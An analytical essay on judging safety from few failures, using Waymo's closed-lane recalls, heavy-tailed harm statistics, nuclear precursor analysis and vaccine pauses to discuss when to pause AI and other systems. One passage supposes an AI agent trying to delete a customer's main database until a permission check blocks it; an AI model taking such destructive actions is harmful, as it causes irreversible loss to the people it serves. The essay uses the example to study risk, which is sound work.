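Waymo acted on this kind of reasoning on April 20, 2026, after one of its cars, with nobody inside, detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. According to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company changed the operating limits of all affected vehicles that day to keep them away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which had the defect.

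One failure could justify this because the car had detected the water. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a defect in which a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. A single failure to detect water may be due to unusual light, but if a car detects the water and drives on, the cause is probably how its software ranks its options, which is the same in every copy.

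An operator can often find out which of these happened by trying to reproduce the failure. If engineers replay the recorded sensor data and the software makes the same choice again, they hardly need statistics to conclude that the software has a defect. The operator of a language model can run the same conversation a thousand times and count how often the bad answer recurs. If it recurs 300 times, the fault is serious for anyone who asks something similar. If it never recurs, the failure was rare, at least with that wording.

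Human drivers can also fail from a common cause. A badly placed sign can fool many of them in one evening, and people trained at the same company share bad habits. But humans vary more, so some of them notice the cones. Their mistakes are also harder to correct. Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet in about two weeks, but nobody can retrain a city's drivers that quickly. A defect with a common cause is therefore more dangerous until it is repaired, but also easier to remove if the repair works.

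How often failures recur depends on how common the triggering condition is. Floods on fast roads are rare in most cities. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* points out that closed lanes are a daily feature of American freeways. A defect triggered by closed lanes will therefore keep causing failures until someone fixes it or keeps the cars away from closures.

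### How clusters shrink the evidence

Failures with a common cause arrive in groups, and a group contains less information about the failure rate than the same number of independent failures. For example, one Waymo car drove into a freeway construction zone on April 11, 2026, five did so on April 19 and seven on May 18.

If these 13 failures were independent, chance would typically move the count by $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.6, which is 28% of the total. If each date was really a single event that caught several cars at once, the usual estimate of the variance is the sum of the squared group sizes:

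$$1^2 + 5^2 + 7^2 = 75$$

The square root of 75 is 8.7, so chance would typically move the total of 13 by 67%. A count of about $13^2/75$, or 2.25, independent failures would have the same relative uncertainty, so the 13 entries give little more information about the failure rate than two independent failures would. This is less than the number of dates because the two large groups dominate the total. The estimate is rough because it rests on three groups, and some of the cars that entered on the same day may have entered at different closures.

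Clustering weakens a clean record as well. If $n$ cars pass the same closure, and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, they provide about as much evidence as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent cars. With a correlation of 0.5, ten cars count as 1.8 and a thousand cars count as 2. Suppose Waymo's cars made 300 clean passes, ten at each of 30 closures. The rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, but the 300 passes are worth only about 55 independent ones, and the bound becomes roughly 5.5%.

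However, a cluster can be excellent evidence of a common cause. If each car had an independent 1% chance of missing a closure, and only five cars came to one, the chance that all five would drive in is 1 in 10 billion. A shared defect, or a very confusing closure, would be a much better explanation. But if 500 cars had come to it, we would expect five to drive in from independent 1% lapses alone, so judging a cluster also requires counting the cars that turned away.

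### Twenty-four cars in closed lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, describes how six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

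The seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18 entered a closed lane by driving between the cones that separated it from an open one, because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, before it knew the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8.

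The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human driver. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began installing the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving from June 25 and finished the installation by June 29.

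Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, presumably including the three cars near Burlingame. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Rivers reports three more such events on November 9.

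| Date in 2026 | Cars that entered closed lanes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | |
| April 19 | 5 | Freeway restrictions and better information about closures |
| May 18 | 7 | Freeway restrictions, recall and new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Another software update |
| November 9 | 3 | California's order, national pause and second recall |

California's DMV mentioned the events of May 18 as well as those of November when it explained its November 11 order, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, then on November 19 filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it still had no final repair and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

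None of the 24 entries led to a reported collision or injury. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the 13 in the spring, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement for the later ones. Waymo did file another recall on the same day after a collision, but that collision happened at an intersection, where something blocked the car's view of an officer directing traffic by hand. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on November 6.

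The count of 24 may be incomplete. Waymo's first recall report says the committee restricted freeway driving in May after considering "these and other events", but doesn't describe the others.

### What the crash record could not contain

Waymo's overall crash record could not have revealed this fault, because it excludes freeways and none of the entries caused a crash.

Even in a record that included freeways, the fault would probably have gone undetected for a long time. Suppose one in 100 entries leads to a crash with a serious injury. The 13 spring entries would then add 0.13 expected crashes to a record in which human drivers would have had 58, which is too small a change to detect in the total. Yet 24 entries in seven months is about 40 a year, so at that pace the fault would cause a serious crash every two or three years, and more often as the service grew. If one in ten entries led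 to such a crash, the fault would cause about four a year, more than Waymo's whole driverless record contained by June 2026.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, and the absence of collisions so far is weak evidence. If each entry had a 10% chance of ending in a collision, 24 independent entries would all end without one about 8% of the time. But cars that enter the same closure share its traffic, its layout and the presence or absence of workers, so their outcomes are not independent. The entries with a public date fall on five days. If each day counted as one independent occasion with a 10% chance of a collision, all five would pass without one about 59% of the time.

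Most of the figures needed to work out how often the cars fail are missing. Waymo told FOX Business that its vehicles navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That makes at least 380,000 encounters from April 11 to May 18, and 13 entries would be one in about 29,000. The failure rate at closed freeway lanes and ramps could be much higher, because the 10,000 are not limited to freeways and many presumably involved driving past roadworks in an open lane. If one encounter in 100 was with a closed freeway lane or ramp, the failure rate was about 1 in 290, and if it was one in 1,000, the rate was about 1 in 29. Waymo also restricted freeway driving for part of that period, which further reduces the number of relevant encounters.

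The recall report contains no exposure figures, so it doesn't show how many cars came to each freeway closure and correctly stayed out. Judging the repair would require those numbers for each software version. Human drivers sometimes enter closed lanes too, so comparing the cars with them would also require knowing how often they do. Crash statistics don't show this, because they leave out drivers who drive out unharmed.

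### Repairs that did not hold

Within seven months, Waymo made three sets of changes to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but cars entered closed lanes again after each one. The seven entries in May followed the changes made after Phoenix, the autumn entries followed the recall software, and the three entries on November 9 came three days after another update.

A failure after a repair is strong evidence about the repair because a good repair makes failures unlikely. Suppose that in June the engineers were 90% confident that the new software would prevent 95% of closure entries, and saw a 10% chance that it would prevent none. The spring entries fell on three dates in 38 days. Over a similar period in the autumn, with the same exposure, the expected number of dates with entries would be about three if the repair was useless and 0.15 if it was good. The autumn entries fell on at least two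 dates, November 5 and 9. The chance of two or more is 80% if the repair was useless and 1% if it was good. The engineers' confidence should fall from 90% to about 10%.

This calculation counts dates instead of cars because the cars on one date are not independent. The result also depends on how many freeway closures the cars came to, which Waymo probably knows but outsiders don't. If they came to three times as many in the autumn as in the spring, the expected number of dates with failures after a good repair would be 0.45, and two or more would be less surprising. The engineers' confidence would then fall only to about 40%.

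A repair can also work partly. The June software may have fixed the faults that Waymo found in the spring, while a different fault that the engineers had missed let cars into closed lanes in the autumn. The danger to road workers is the same whichever fault was responsible, but knowing which it was helps predict whether the next repair will hold. If an old fault survived, the tests of the repair were inadequate, and if a different fault was responsible, there may be others.

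Waymo's record with school buses raises similar doubts. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. All affected cars had received new software by December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that software had worked in nearly 3,000 vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

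To interpret that last fact, we also need to know how many school buses the cars met before and after the repair. They may have met many more in the year after it than in the months before, so most violations could have come afterwards even if the rate per bus had fallen. The later violations do show that the repair didn't eliminate the behaviour, and a moderate reduction may not be good enough when the failure is a car passing a bus while children get off.

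### Was the suspension proportionate?

Supporters of the suspension can point out that the same dangerous behaviour kept returning after Waymo had changed its software and procedures to prevent it. That argument doesn't depend on 24 being a large number. After the first recall, TNW argued that a service which can't reliably detect cones and closure signs was not ready for freeways. By November there was much more evidence for that view, because the problem had continued after Waymo tried to fix it and resumed service.

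The restriction was also fairly narrow. Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. The company could still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo itself had restricted freeway driving after six entries in April and again after seven in May, so the state was using a measure that the company had already found reasonable. Its decision to pause in other states fits the logic of a common cause. (The company may also have wanted to avoid similar orders elsewhere.)

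Critics can reply that nobody was hurt and that nobody outside Waymo knows the failure rate. Potter reported that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". If its cars had correctly avoided tens of thousands of freeway closures in the autumn, 11 entries might compare well with human drivers' record. The suspension also moves passengers into other cars, whose drivers make mistakes too, so a regulator that compares a driverless car with perfect driving could make the roads less safe.

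The publicity is another reason for caution. A video of the car that tried to pass the highway patrol spread widely on social media, and people often react more strongly to an algorithm's error than to the same error by a human. The incident also differed from the construction entries because the car had to understand a moving line of police vehicles instead of cones or signs. It shouldn't count as a recurrence of the same fault, although it may indicate a broader weakness with temporary traffic restrictions.

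A narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars off stretches with planned roadworks, might not have been enough. Waymo's June remedy already included operational changes to identify planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them, but its cars still entered zones in the autumn. Such a rule would also miss unannounced closures after crashes. Limiting driverless freeway travel at night might have been a better compromise if most closures happen then, but the public reports don't give the times of the entries.

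The suspension seems proportionate, mainly because the repairs had failed. After the single entry on April 11, a ban on all freeway driving would have been hard to defend unless engineers could show that the car would do the same at other closures. By November 11, there were 24 known entries, in at least two metropolitan areas and after three sets of changes. Even if the cars fail at only a small share of closures, California had little reason to accept another assurance from Waymo without new evidence.

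The critics' argument about exposure is more persuasive about lifting the order. The DMV wants proof that the cars handle construction zones reliably, but a month without an entry proves little if the cars met few closures in that month. By the rule of three, Waymo would need 300 independent closures without an entry to put the upper bound on its entry rate at 1 in 100, and 3,000 to put it at 1 in 1,000. It can collect some of these on freeways with specialists aboard, as long as it counts any takeover a specialist had to make as a failure. The closures should be different ones, because 300 passes by the same row of cones on Route 101 would count as only a few independent closures.

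## What if a few incidents cause most of the harm?

Even 3,000 closures without an entry would put an upper bound only on how often Waymo's cars enter closed lanes, not on how much harm an entry does. For some kinds of failure, harm varies so much between incidents that the number of incidents is a poor guide to the total harm. Harm is *heavy-tailed* when a few very large incidents make up most of the total.

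### Why 200 incidents can be too few

The usual model for such harm is the *Pareto distribution*. If the smallest incident does harm $m$, the probability that an incident does more harm than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is the *tail exponent*, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Incidents ten times as large are $10^\alpha$ times as rare, so they are 1,000 times as rare if $\alpha$ is 3 but only about 13 times as rare if $\alpha$ is 1.1.

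Suppose the harm per incident from an AI agent follows a Pareto distribution with exponent $\alpha = 1.1$ and a minimum of 1. The average harm is then $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, or 11. Incidents with harm above $x$ contribute a share $x^{-0.1}$ of the expected harm, so half of it comes from incidents with harm above 1,024. Only one incident in 2,048 is that large.

An operator who has recorded 200 incidents has a 91% chance of having seen none of these. The recorded average will then be around 5.5, half the true value. In the other 9% of cases, a single huge incident usually pushes the average above 11, and the operator may conclude that the agent has become more dangerous when it has not changed.

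Collecting more data improves the estimate very slowly. Four times as much data normally halves the typical error of an average, but with an exponent of 1.1 it takes roughly $2^{11}$ times as much, so the operator would need about 400,000 incidents.

If the exponent is 1 or lower, the mean is infinite. No real harm is infinite, and Chen and Wang (2024) acknowledge in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the world's wealth limits financial losses. They defend infinite-mean models because these models often fit the data better than the alternatives. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the recorded average tends to keep rising as more incidents are recorded. With an exponent of 0.7, recording ten times as many incidents typically raises the average by a factor of 2.7.

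### Estimating the tail

Small incidents can be misleading about large ones, so statisticians often discard them. In the *peaks-over-threshold* method, they choose a high threshold and study only the amounts by which incidents exceed it. A theorem of extreme value theory justifies this. For a large class of distributions, the chance that an incident above the threshold exceeds it by more than $w$ is approximately

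$$\left(1+\frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and, for a heavy tail, $\xi$ is $1/\alpha$. The shape of the distribution below the threshold no longer matters.

A simpler method, the Hill estimator, needs only a pocket calculator. Suppose five incidents exceeded a threshold of 100, with harms of 120, 150, 250, 600 and 2,000. Dividing each harm by 100, taking natural logarithms and averaging them gives 1.26. The estimated exponent is 1 divided by that average, or 0.79. The mean is finite only if the exponent is above 1, and the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.63, so five incidents are too few to tell whether it is. Estimating the exponent to within 10% takes about 400 incidents above the threshold. Since Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the largest 1 to 5% of the data, the full record would have to contain about 8,000 to 40,000 incidents.

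Harm usually has an upper limit, even if nobody has ever come near it. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose an adjustment for this. If harm $y$ lies between a minimum $L$ and a maximum $H$, they replace it with

$$z = L - H\ln\left(\frac{H-y}{H-L}\right)$$

For harms far below the maximum, $z$ is almost the same as $y$, but it goes to infinity as $y$ approaches $H$. The analyst fits an unlimited tail to $z$, then converts back to get a finite average for $y$ instead of an infinite one. Taleb and Cirillo call this average the *shadow mean*. For an exponent of 0.7, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of a million, the shadow mean is 186. If the maximum is ten million, it roughly doubles to 374. The analyst therefore has to know the maximum from something other than the incident record. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies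 the method to pandemics, where the maximum is easy to find because no disease can kill more people than are alive at the time.

### Severity in other fields

Chen and Wang collect exponents from many fields, including cyber losses and banks' operational losses, which come from causes such as fraud, human error and failed systems. Three other works give estimates for comparison. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber events that hit several companies at once, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers nuclear accidents, and *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) covers bank losses from a second database.

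| Kind of loss | Tail exponent | Losses ten times as large are rarer by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | 0.55 | 3.5 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Cyber losses | 0.6–0.7 | 4–5 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber events with several victims | 0.74 | 5.5 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Bank losses, eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 | 5–16 | Chen and Wang |
| Bank losses, weekly totals | 1.63 | 42 | *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* |

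Cyber losses are probably the most similar to AI losses, because both can spread through software that many organisations share. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median malicious data breach cost $0.5 million and the average one $25 million. The paper's exponents are typically below 0.5, even lower than those in the table. However, the analysis could use only 3,792 of 132,126 recorded events, because the rest lacked a loss figure or company details. If large losses are more likely to become public, such data make the tail look heavier than it is.

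The largest losses may also be rarer than a Pareto tail would predict. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) reports that 5% of losses exceed $10 million, 1.4% exceed $100 million and 0.17% exceed $1 billion. Losses above $100 million are therefore 3.6 times rarer than those above $10 million, and losses above $1 billion are 8 times rarer again, whereas a Pareto tail would give the same factor both times. The paper fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve and the mean is finite. Henderson and colleagues could not rule out a lognormal either. Extrapolating their Pareto fit, they estimated that an event 100 times as large as the largest in their data would happen once every 206 years on average, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

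The history of nuclear accidents shows how a falling count and a falling median cost can both mislead. Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 accidents and found that they became less frequent from the 1970s on. Among accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage since 1946.

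Nuclear engineers dispute this use of the record. They usually estimate risk by working through the ways a particular plant could fail, and some argue that past accidents are a poor guide because the industry changes its designs after each one. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in the losses of companies that also learn from their mistakes. Both arguments have merit, but AI developers change their systems far more often than nuclear operators do.

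Estimates for banks differ on whether the mean is finite. Six of the eight business lines had exponents below 1, but only two were clearly below. The second database gives an exponent of 1.63, at which incidents more than 1,000 times the minimum contribute about 1% of the expected harm, compared with half at 1.1. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure that any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. It would be unwise to let a deployment decision depend on whether an estimate falls above or below 1.

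### What is known about AI incidents

No comparable exponent exists for AI incidents, mainly because the databases rarely record the amount of harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyse 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which rates severity from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and ten are rated 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse one level is than the next. If each step up doubles the harm, the ten incidents rated 5 together did about a seventh as much harm as the 1,166 rated 1. If each step multiplies the harm by ten, they did 86 times as much.

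Public databases also miss many minor incidents. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) identified 72 reliability failures in the AI Incident Database, 29 of which involved deaths or injuries. AI failures in general can't cause death or injury nearly that often, so the database's sample must be very unrepresentative.

Insurers offer little evidence on this so far. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes the number of clearly confirmed AI losses as limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds signs that incidents per use are falling while the largest losses are growing, from an invented refund policy at Air Canada in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits. Its warning that losses "could become heavy-tailed" is a forecast, not a measurement. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says that analogues such as cloud outages are the only way to calibrate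 a model of AI catastrophes.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm. Their average estimate was a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm caused by false or misleading information from AI between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continue. These estimates are useful for deciding what to monitor, but they can't replace data on losses.

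The evidence is better on the severity of errors in language models' answers. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 models 10,000 questions and scored every error on a severity scale up to 4, for confident fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each made errors on 58.6% of the questions, so an operator who compared only their error rates would have missed a difference in severity. In the upper part of the scale, each extra point made errors 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

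Wang also tried to predict severe errors on hard questions from errors on easy ones. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none. This is a reason to be wary of inferring the rate of severe failures from many mild ones. It doesn't establish that AI harm is heavy-tailed, because the scale stops at 4 and measures how wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does. A pure power law was also not the best fit for any model's scores.

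### Weights and separate limits

The obvious remedy is to give severe failures more weight. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates three quantities that a weight needs to keep apart:

$$\text{expected harm per use} = P(\text{failure}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failure}) \times \text{average severity of the harm}$$

The weight of a failure is the chance that this kind of failure does harm, multiplied by the average size of that harm. If a certain kind of failure does harm one time in 100, and that harm averages $500,000, each such failure should count as $5,000, whether or not it hurt anybody.

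Weighting incidents can change the conclusion, but so can assigning the wrong weights. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weights 75 self-driving incidents on a scale of 1, 3, 10 or 50. The plain count showed no trend, while the weighted total seemed to rise, although chance could explain the rise ($p = 0.078$). No incident got a 50, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018, because the ratings came from a field about national security. If those two crashes had each been weighted 50, they would have made up more than a third of the weighted total.

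A weighted total also allows improvements in one class to hide deterioration in another. Suppose an agent has 1,000 minor failures a month with a weight of 1. If these fall by 10%, the total stays the same even if the agent also has its first failure with a weight of 100. A rollback trigger therefore needs a separate limit for each severity class, such as these for every million tasks:

| Severity | Failures expected at the acceptable rate | Act when the count reaches | False alarm |
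|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 100 | 125 | 0.9% |
| Serious | 1 | 4 | 1.9% |
| Catastrophic | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |

The chance of a false alarm in at least one class is about 3%. To keep it there, an operator who adds more classes has to make a false alarm less likely in each one. The last row has a more serious problem, because one catastrophic failure is overwhelming evidence that the rate is too high but comes too late to prevent the catastrophe. For that class, the operator has to act on near misses.

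### How close was the near miss?

Nuclear regulators have a method for deciding how seriously to take a near miss. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its *accident precursor* programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A precursor is an event that could have led to severe damage to the reactor core if other things had also gone wrong.

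Analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which lists the sequences of failures that lead to core damage and the probability of each step. They treat the failures that occurred as certain and recalculate the probability of core damage. In a simplified example, a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. If the second generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in 20, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. NRC policy in the 1990s set a separate limit of one significant precursor a year.

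Most events turn out to be unimportant. In 2024, the NRC received 165 event reports and screened out 141 before any detailed analysis (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* covers 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 had more than a 1 in a million chance of leading to an accident, 26 had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and three, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, had more than a 1 in 10 chance. Even if each precursor had only the lowest probability in its band, the three worst would account for 0.30 of the 0.36 expected accidents. Near misses are evidently heavy-tailed too, so a plain count of them has the same weakness as one of failures.

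An AI operator can do a similar calculation. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's main database and a permission check blocks it. If 5% of customers have given the agent that permission, and 10% of those have no working backup, the same attempt would permanently destroy data 0.5% of the time. If such a loss costs $10 million, the operator should count each near miss as $50,000 of expected harm.

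The operator can measure much of this by counting permissions, testing backups and replaying the attempt on a copy of the system without the check. The main danger is treating safeguards as independent when they aren't. Customers who are careless with permissions may also be careless with backups, and if half of these customers have no backup, the probability is 2.5%. A second AI model that checks the first may miss the same errors. The nuclear version also mostly stops at core damage, and *The fair reward problem* (2019) recommends paying more attention to how severe the resulting accident would be.

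### Can a tail argument justify stopping anything?

Someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any system, and no record of ordinary incidents will rule it out. If the harm from that catastrophe has an infinite mean, weighing expected harms against benefits gives absurd results. Chen and Wang discuss the St Petersburg lottery, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite. Few people would pay more than $20 to play, but a player who cared only about expected money should prefer even a millionth of this lottery to any fixed sum. By the same logic, a one-in-a-million chance of infinite-mean harm would outweigh any benefit an AI system could have. If switching the system off carried a similar risk, that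 risk would also outweigh any benefit of switching it off.

Physical limits on harm make the expected harm finite. A car that enters a closed lane may kill several people but not thousands, so the chance of extreme harm adds little to the case for the Waymo suspension. The limit would be much higher for a faulty update that reached the whole fleet at once. For other systems, the limit may be so high that extreme harm still matters to the decision. Taleb and Cirillo note that a company can't lose more than it is worth, but this limits only the company's loss, not the harm it does to others.

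Caps on exposure are more useful because an operator can choose them. In the example with an exponent of 1.1, stopping every incident when its harm reaches 1,000 would cut the average from 11 to 6, even with the same number of incidents. With an exponent of 0.7, the same cap would reduce the average from infinite to about 24. Spending limits, narrow permissions and gradual releases can all limit exposure. But capping the harm from each copy of an agent can still leave a large total when one cause affects every copy. If 100,000 copies may each spend $1,000, a shared defect could cost $100 million. Taleb and Cirillo point out that reinsurers face the same problem when they hold many capped contracts on a single source of risk.

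Rare, severe incidents matter less to a deployment decision if the operator can undo the harm before it spreads. A bank can refund a wrong charge, and a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can retrieve medical records once strangers have copied them. Rolling back an agent can prevent further mistakes, but it doesn't undo the harm already done. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows in a formal model that detecting harmful actions and being able to reverse harm cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible.

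For many systems, these replies defeat the argument. A film-recommendation service whose errors are small, separate and easy to correct shouldn't shut down just because someone can describe a disaster. The argument remains strong for an agent that can make irreversible changes in thousands of companies at once, particularly if a near miss has already shown how the harm would happen. In that case, the operator can often remove the dangerous permission and keep the rest of the service running.

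## How should the cost of stopping be weighed against the cost of continuing?

The decision is easy when an operator can remove one dangerous permission and keep everything else running, but harder when stopping would take something valuable away from users and nobody yet knows whether the system is dangerous.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose an operator has seen some worrying failures and begins a review that will establish whether the system is unacceptably dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that it is, $L$ the net loss from running it during the review if it is, and $G$ the benefit lost by pausing it if it isn't. Running the system then costs $pL$ on average, and pausing it costs $(1-p)G$. Pausing is better when $pL$ is larger than $(1-p)G$, which is the same as

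$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If $L$ is 20 times $G$, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. For the AI agent whose latest update had a 1% chance of containing a serious defect, one failure in 5,000 uses raised that chance to 6%, and one failure in 10,000 uses lowered it to 0.05%. With these costs, the operator should pause the agent in the first case but not in the second.

If each pause has a 5% chance of being necessary, about 19 out of 20 will turn out to be unnecessary. Pausing is still reasonable, because the one necessary pause prevents about as much loss as the other 19 cause.

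Conventional statistical significance is the wrong standard because it doesn't depend on how bad each mistake would be. An operator who waited to be 95% sure of the danger would be acting as if a needless pause were 19 times as bad as running a dangerous system. A high threshold is right for some systems. If a film-recommendation service loses ten times as much by pausing as it would by running with a fault, it should pause only when the probability of a fault exceeds about 91%.

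### Waiting for evidence, or stopping only in part

A pause loses much less benefit than a withdrawal if the suspicion proves wrong. If a system has three useful years left and the review takes a month, a needless withdrawal loses 36 months of benefit and a needless pause loses one. The operator should pause the system and investigate before withdrawing it permanently, unless already almost certain that the suspicion is right.

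Evidence that will arrive very soon can justify a short delay before pausing, because some costs of a pause don't depend on its length. For example, airlines have to rebook passengers when planes are grounded, and some users of a paused service never come back. Suppose pausing an acceptable system costs 1 a day plus a fixed 50, and running a dangerous one costs 20 a day. If the answer will arrive tomorrow, pausing is worthwhile when the probability that the system is dangerous is above 72%. If it will take 30 days, the threshold is 12%. The danger is that an operator keeps expecting the answer tomorrow and runs the system for 30 days, even though each day's decision looks reasonable by itself.

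Pausing the system can slow down the review if the evidence it needs comes only from real use. But when failures are severe, gathering that evidence means people get hurt, so the operator should first try replaying old cases or running the system under supervision.

Partial restrictions make it reasonable to act on much weaker suspicion. Suppose again that $L$ is 20 times $G$, and that a restriction would prevent 90% of the loss while giving up 10% of the benefit. The restriction is better than doing nothing once the probability of danger exceeds 0.6%, and a full pause becomes better than the restriction above 31%. These figures depend on the restriction working as well as the operator thinks. If it prevents only half of the loss, a full pause becomes better above 8%.

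### Three decisions on a handful of cases

Regulators of vaccines and aircraft have made such decisions on very small counts.

| | Failures seen | Exposure | First decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield vaccine, 1999 | 15 reports of blocked bowels | About 1.5 million doses | Suspend | Real risk, vaccine withdrawn |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, 2021 | 6 cases of a rare clot | More than 6.8 million doses | Pause | Resumed after ten days |
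| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | 1 crash, after a near miss on the previous flight | About 240 aircraft in service | Keep flying | Second crash, grounded for 20 months |

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes 15 vaccinated infants who developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. All 15 recovered, but eight needed surgery.

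Twelve of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, fewer than the 14 to 16 expected by chance among that many doses. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number could have been much higher. The CDC therefore looked at two sources that didn't depend on voluntary reports, a health organisation in northern California and hospitals in Minnesota. The Californian data suggested that the risk was 5.7 times as high in the week after a dose, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 50. Neither source had enough cases for a statistically significant result.

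Together they are more convincing. They had four cases in the week after a dose, when the usual rate predicts about 0.7. Chance alone would produce four or more about 0.5% of the time. (This rough calculation ignores differences in age.) Trials before licensing had already hinted at a problem, so it seems fair to start with a 10% probability of a fivefold increase in risk. The four cases would raise that probability to about 80%.

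A pause would also have done unusually little harm. In most of the country, the rotavirus season was still four to six months away, and the CDC expected more data within several months. It gave both reasons in July 1999 when it recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The recommendation was clearly right under the cost rule, even though the CDC called the evidence inconclusive.

The permanent withdrawal later that year is more debatable. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* estimates that the vaccine caused one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. Rotavirus put about 50,000 American children under five in hospital each year, or about 125 for every 10,000 births. Even a moderately effective vaccine would have prevented far more hospital stays than it caused. In defence of the withdrawal, American hospitals could treat most rotavirus cases, and the disease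 killed about 20 children a year. A doctor who vaccinates a healthy infant also has a special responsibility for any harm that follows.

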